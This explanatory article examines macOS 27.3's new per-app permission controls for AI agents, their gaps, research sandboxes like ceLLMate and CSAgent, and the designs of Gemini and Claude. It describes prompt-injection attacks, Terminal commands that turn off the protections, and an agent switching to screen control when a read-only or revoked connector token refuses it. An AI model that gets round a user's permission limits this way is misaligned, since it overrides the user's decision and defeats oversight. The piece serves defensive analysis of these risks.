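In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., noticed that Meta's Muse app for the Mac could access his messages, although he thought he had denied it permission. Meta replied that the feature is entirely opt-in and that Aten must have granted access, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. Engadget doesn't establish who was right. If Aten did grant access without realizing it, a clearer permission screen might have prevented the mistake. But if the app got around his refusal, the fault is more serious, and clearer wording wouldn't fix it.

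Apple announced on October 2 that it would add controls, according to Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026). Apple wrote that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that the risks would grow as AI agents became more autonomous. Engadget links this notice to Aten's report, but the passages it quotes don't name Meta.

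Apple released the first beta of macOS 27.3 on November 3, a week after 27.2, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases First macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Beta* (2026). The new permissions arrived in the second beta on November 16. Version 27.3 was still in testing on December 1, when MacRumors published *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). The final release should come in December, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, though Apple could still change the details.

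### What a user can choose in 27.3

Apple's developer post of November 16, quoted in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), splits Device Control and Data Access into two settings. Accessibility is for assistive technologies, such as screen readers and voice control. System & App Protection Override is for apps that control other apps or automate tasks, which includes most GUI agents. A screen reader has to work in every app its user opens, while an agent may need access to only one or two.

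Suppose a user wants an agent to sort messages in Apple's Mail app. The process goes roughly like this:

1. In the Privacy & Security settings, the user adds the agent to the list under System & App Protection Override.
2. macOS offers a choice between selecting particular apps and bypassing system protections altogether. The user clicks "Choose Apps" and selects Mail.
3. In a menu next to Mail, the user picks "Ask First", so that the agent needs permission before it controls Mail, or "At Any Time".
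4. While the agent controls Mail, macOS shows an indicator in the menu bar.

The agent can no longer use this permission to control Messages or Photos unless the user adds them. With Full Disk Access, the user can similarly choose which protected folders the agent can access.

A user can still grant everything, but it takes more effort. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes clicking a red "OK" button for each type of access, then entering a password and confirming again. These steps make an accidental grant much less likely, but they do less to protect a user who is following an agent's setup instructions and wants to finish.

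Those instructions matter because an app can't tell macOS which folders it needs, or find out which ones the user has allowed. With OAuth, an app names the scopes it wants and the consent screen lists them. On the Mac, the developer has to tell users elsewhere what to choose. Apple advises users who aren't sure to hold off on granting access and contact the developer. A developer who wants fewer support requests has a reason to recommend full access to everyone.

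Developers also have to make their apps work with whatever the user selects. An agent that can use ten apps could face 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of permitted apps. Kevin Grant, whose criticism Tsai quotes, doubts that developers will handle all the combinations or that users will understand them. He would prefer apps to present the combinations they need in plain terms. The Apple commentator John Gruber liked the design better than Grant did and wrote that it gives users more control over their Macs.

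The new process applies only to new requests. An agent that received Full Disk Access in September keeps it after the update. To limit that agent to certain folders, the user has to remove its access and add it again.

Apple also lets developers of backup apps and assistive technologies request an entitlement, a special permission that preserves the earlier experience for new installations. Apple will have to decide what counts as assistive technology, since an agent that operates a Mac for somebody who can't use a mouse would fit either setting.

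### Mail without a read-only option

When a user selects Mail, the agent can do anything there that the user can. Apple's article doesn't describe separate choices for reading and sending, so an agent allowed into Mail to summarize an inbox can also reply to a message or delete a folder.

Write A for the set of apps the user selects and R(u, a) for everything user u can do in app a. For control of apps, the limits compare like this:

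macOS 27.2: the union of R(u, a) over every app a on the Mac

macOS 27.3 with selected apps: the union of R(u, a) over every a in A

API token that can only read mail: R(u, Mail) ∩ P(read)

The Mac's new setting limits which apps an agent can control but not what it can do inside them, so how much safety it adds depends on the apps the user selects. An agent confined to a drawing program can ruin some drawings, while an agent that can control Safari can open every site where the user is signed in. A user who leaves out Mail but selects Safari may therefore still give the agent access to the same messages through webmail.

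Terminal, the Mac's app for shell commands, is even riskier. An agent that can type there can run programs with whatever access the user has given Terminal. Tsai notes that controlling other apps can also expose some of the data that Full Disk Access protects.

As Apple describes "Ask First," the agent asks before it controls an app but not before each action, so the option doesn't limit what the agent may do there once the user agrees. A user who agrees so that the agent can read one message hasn't seen or approved the reply it sends a minute later. Asking more often would bring back prompt fatigue, which Macs have had before. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia's Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) criticized a beta version that asked users every week to reauthorize apps that record the screen.

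Developers have asked for narrower permissions instead. Tsai wants read-only access to files, because he would be more comfortable sharing data that an app can't damage. He already blocks most apps from the network, so he worries less that an app will send out what it reads. A German article, *macOS 27.3*, gives the example of a file search tool, which needs to know where files are but not what they contain. It also describes proposals for permissions that expire after a set time and for folders that always stay off limits. A time limit would suit an agent that someone uses briefly and then forgets about.

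The same update, 27.3, also extends a structured route by letting developers create actions for Siri, Apple's assistant, to carry out. A mail app's developer could offer Siri an action for drafting messages but none for sending them. The developer can't separate the two for an outside agent that clicks in the app's window.

### An indicator that users can't dismiss

Early testers on Reddit complained most about the menu bar indicator, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. Several said that it appears whenever an app uses system-level control and that they couldn't hide it. One found it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows.

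The complaint also points to a safety problem. A window manager may run all day, and a user who always sees a reminder about it is less likely to notice when an agent starts controlling Mail. Letting people hide the reminder for a trusted utility would help them notice it when an agent triggers it. Even then, the reminder would show only that one app is controlling another, so the user would have to look at Mail to find out what the agent was doing.

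Some testers turned the protections off. The German article describes four Terminal commands that disabled parts of the second beta, including the new warnings, the limits on particular apps and the indicator. TecnoAndroid reports that the third beta removed some of these switches. This is especially useful against agents, because an agent with administrator rights in Terminal could have run the commands itself. The password that macOS requires before granting full access likewise protects the user only if the agent doesn't know it.

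Users also can't easily review or revoke a permission that the settings don't list. Tsai, who develops Mac software, still hears from customers whose apps ask for permission to automate other apps but never appear in the settings. Resetting the permission records sometimes fails too, and in the worst cases Tsai describes, the user has to reinstall macOS.

### Rules about what a click does

To allow reading but not sending, a computer has to know what each click will do. *ceLLMate* (2025), a research design for a browser sandbox, addresses this with what it calls an agent sitemap, which translates low-level browser activity into named actions. Rules can then refer to the names. For a webmail site, they might look like this:

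```
read message:   allow
create draft:   allow
send message:   deny
```

If the agent follows planted instructions and clicks "Send", the sandbox recognizes the action and blocks it. The rule doesn't depend on where the button is or how the agent interprets it. It resembles an API scope, although the agent still acts through the page's interface.

ceLLMate gives much of the work of writing the map and the rules to the website, which knows what its own pages do. The website writes mandatory rules, and a model uses the user's request to predict which further limits the task needs. The model can misread the request and allow too much. Websites also need a reason to take part, and a website that opposes outside agents, as Amazon does, might write rules that forbid everything. The paper reports that the sandbox blocked several types of prompt injection attack with negligible slowdown, but that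 result can't be extended to unmapped websites.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* describes CSAgent, a system that checks an agent's actions in the operating system. It allows an action only for particular user intents and in particular contexts. A rule might allow a click on "Delete" if the user asked to clear old drafts and the Drafts folder is open, but block the same click in the inbox. CSAgent can apply such rules to API requests, shell commands and clicks, so an agent wouldn't escape them by switching between them.

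App developers write CSAgent's rules with the help of automated tools, which they need because an app with 200 controls and ten common purposes has 2,000 pairs of control and purpose to consider, before counting contexts. In the paper's tests, the system stopped more than 99% of attacks. But it had rules for the apps in those tests, and an update that adds or changes a control could leave the rules out of date.

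### A separate computer or account

Users who can't get such detailed rules can give the agent access to less, for example by confining it to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system. A user could copy three spreadsheets into the virtual machine and let the agent control everything there. If the agent deleted the copies, the originals would be safe, and the user could return the virtual machine to an earlier state.

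This protection ends once the user signs in to an online account. If the user signs in to Gmail inside the virtual machine, the agent can send email as the user, and restoring the machine won't unsend it.

A separate user account on the same Mac needs less setup but isolates the agent less well. The user would have to withhold Full Disk Access from the agent, because that permission allows access to the data of other accounts on the Mac.

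A separate email account can also limit which of a user's messages the agent can read, a distinction macOS doesn't make. A user could forward only invoices to a new address and sign the agent in to that mailbox alone. The agent could then read the invoices but none of the user's other mail. Anything it sent would come from its own address, though it could still send the invoices to a stranger.

### Gemini arrives three days later

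On November 19, Google launched computer use for its Gemini model on the Mac. According to Cross's summary of Google's documentation in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (2026), subscribers can have the agent work across apps, local files and browsers, for example to process a batch of files or assemble a presentation. Gemini works in an isolated background window with a live preview, and the user can pause or stop it.

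Google also lets users choose which apps Gemini may use, and Gemini asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. These checks are in the agent's own software, while Apple's are in the operating system. Google can consider the task when deciding whether to ask. Apple's limit is more useful if Gemini's software makes a mistake, because macOS doesn't rely on the agent to report what it is about to do.

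Permission can accumulate. In Google's design, "Always allow" applies to later tasks as well as the current one. If Aₖ is the set of apps a user always allows during task k, then after n tasks:

Apps available without asking = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

If a user always allows an agent to use Mail, and later does the same for a browser, the agent can use both. Instructions planted in an email could then make it act on a website. Google warns about this kind of attack, and International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* notes that Apple's controls don't eliminate prompt injection. They can reduce the number of apps a hijacked agent reaches. Google considers code editors and developer tools riskier than other apps because an agent might run shell commands there.

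Gemini can also read login codes that appear in messaging and other desktop apps, much as Comet's assistant read one in Gmail. Leaving Messages off the list of permitted apps would keep text message codes from the agent, unless they appear somewhere else it can see.

Google keeps backups of files that Gemini changes, but they expire within 24 hours or after a new prompt. A user who gives Gemini a second job before checking the first may be unable to undo a mistake. Cross reports no tests of how often Gemini asks for confirmation when it should, so Google's confirmations can't be compared with those of OpenAI's Operator.

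### When a connector gives way to the screen

Anthropic's Claude desktop products use a connector first and turn to the screen only when no connector exists for the job. For most tasks, this order should make the agent easier to limit and its log easier to read. Anthropic also blocks some apps by default.

The fallback can undo a narrow grant, however. Suppose a user gives an agent's email connector a token that can only read messages, and the agent can also open the same mailbox in a browser where the user is signed in. Its authority over the mailbox is then:

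(R(u) ∩ P(read)) ∪ R(u) = R(u)

The agent can already do everything the token allows by clicking through the screen, so the token's limit makes no difference to what the agent can do. If the user asks for a reply to a message, the connector can't send it, but the agent can open the browser and click "Send". Michael and Roesner found a similar gap in ChatGPT, whose agent mode could use Gmail through a browser without the approval its connector required.

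Revocation can fail in the same way. If the user cancels the token, the agent may treat the broken connector as a missing one, switch to the screen and continue. Its software should distinguish a service that has no connector from one whose connector has denied access. Using the screen may be reasonable when there is no connector, but a denial may be what the user wanted, so the agent should stop and report it.

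A user can close part of this gap on macOS 27.3 by leaving Mail off the list of apps the agent may control. The browser is harder to restrict, because an agent allowed to use it for one site can also reach the others. The user could give the agent a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to their email, or block the webmail site in the browser. The user has to restrict each service on every route the agent could use to reach it.
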